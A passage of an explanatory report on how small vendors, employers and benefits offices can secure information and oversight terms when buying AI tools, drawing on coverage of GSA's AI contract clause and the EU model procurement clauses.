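Small vendors can be in the same position as their customers. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), which discusses an early draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to a federal department. The company gets its AI from a larger supplier on online terms it can't negotiate. It can't reliably promise its customers notice of updates if the supplier doesn't notify it. Contractors may be responsible for their suppliers' models under the final clause too, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This gives them a reason to choose suppliers that share information, if there are any.

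DRCF found that private buyers have less guidance than public ones. An employer with 30 staff can borrow individual terms from the Commission's clauses, which IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes as a library that companies can use too. It will rarely get every term it wants, so for hiring software it might first ask for error rates by group and records of each candidate's score, because it can't reconstruct either if only the vendor has the data. A trade association could ask on behalf of its members. If the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the employer will have to assign competent reviewers once that duty applies, even if the vendor refuses these terms.

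A small benefits office can save a copy of the screen on which a caseworker made her decision, keep its own list of mistakes and test its staff with known errors, all without the vendor's help. It should first check that the licence allows such tests. If the vendor forbids them, the office would be better off with a simple rule about income gaps that its caseworkers can read and correct.
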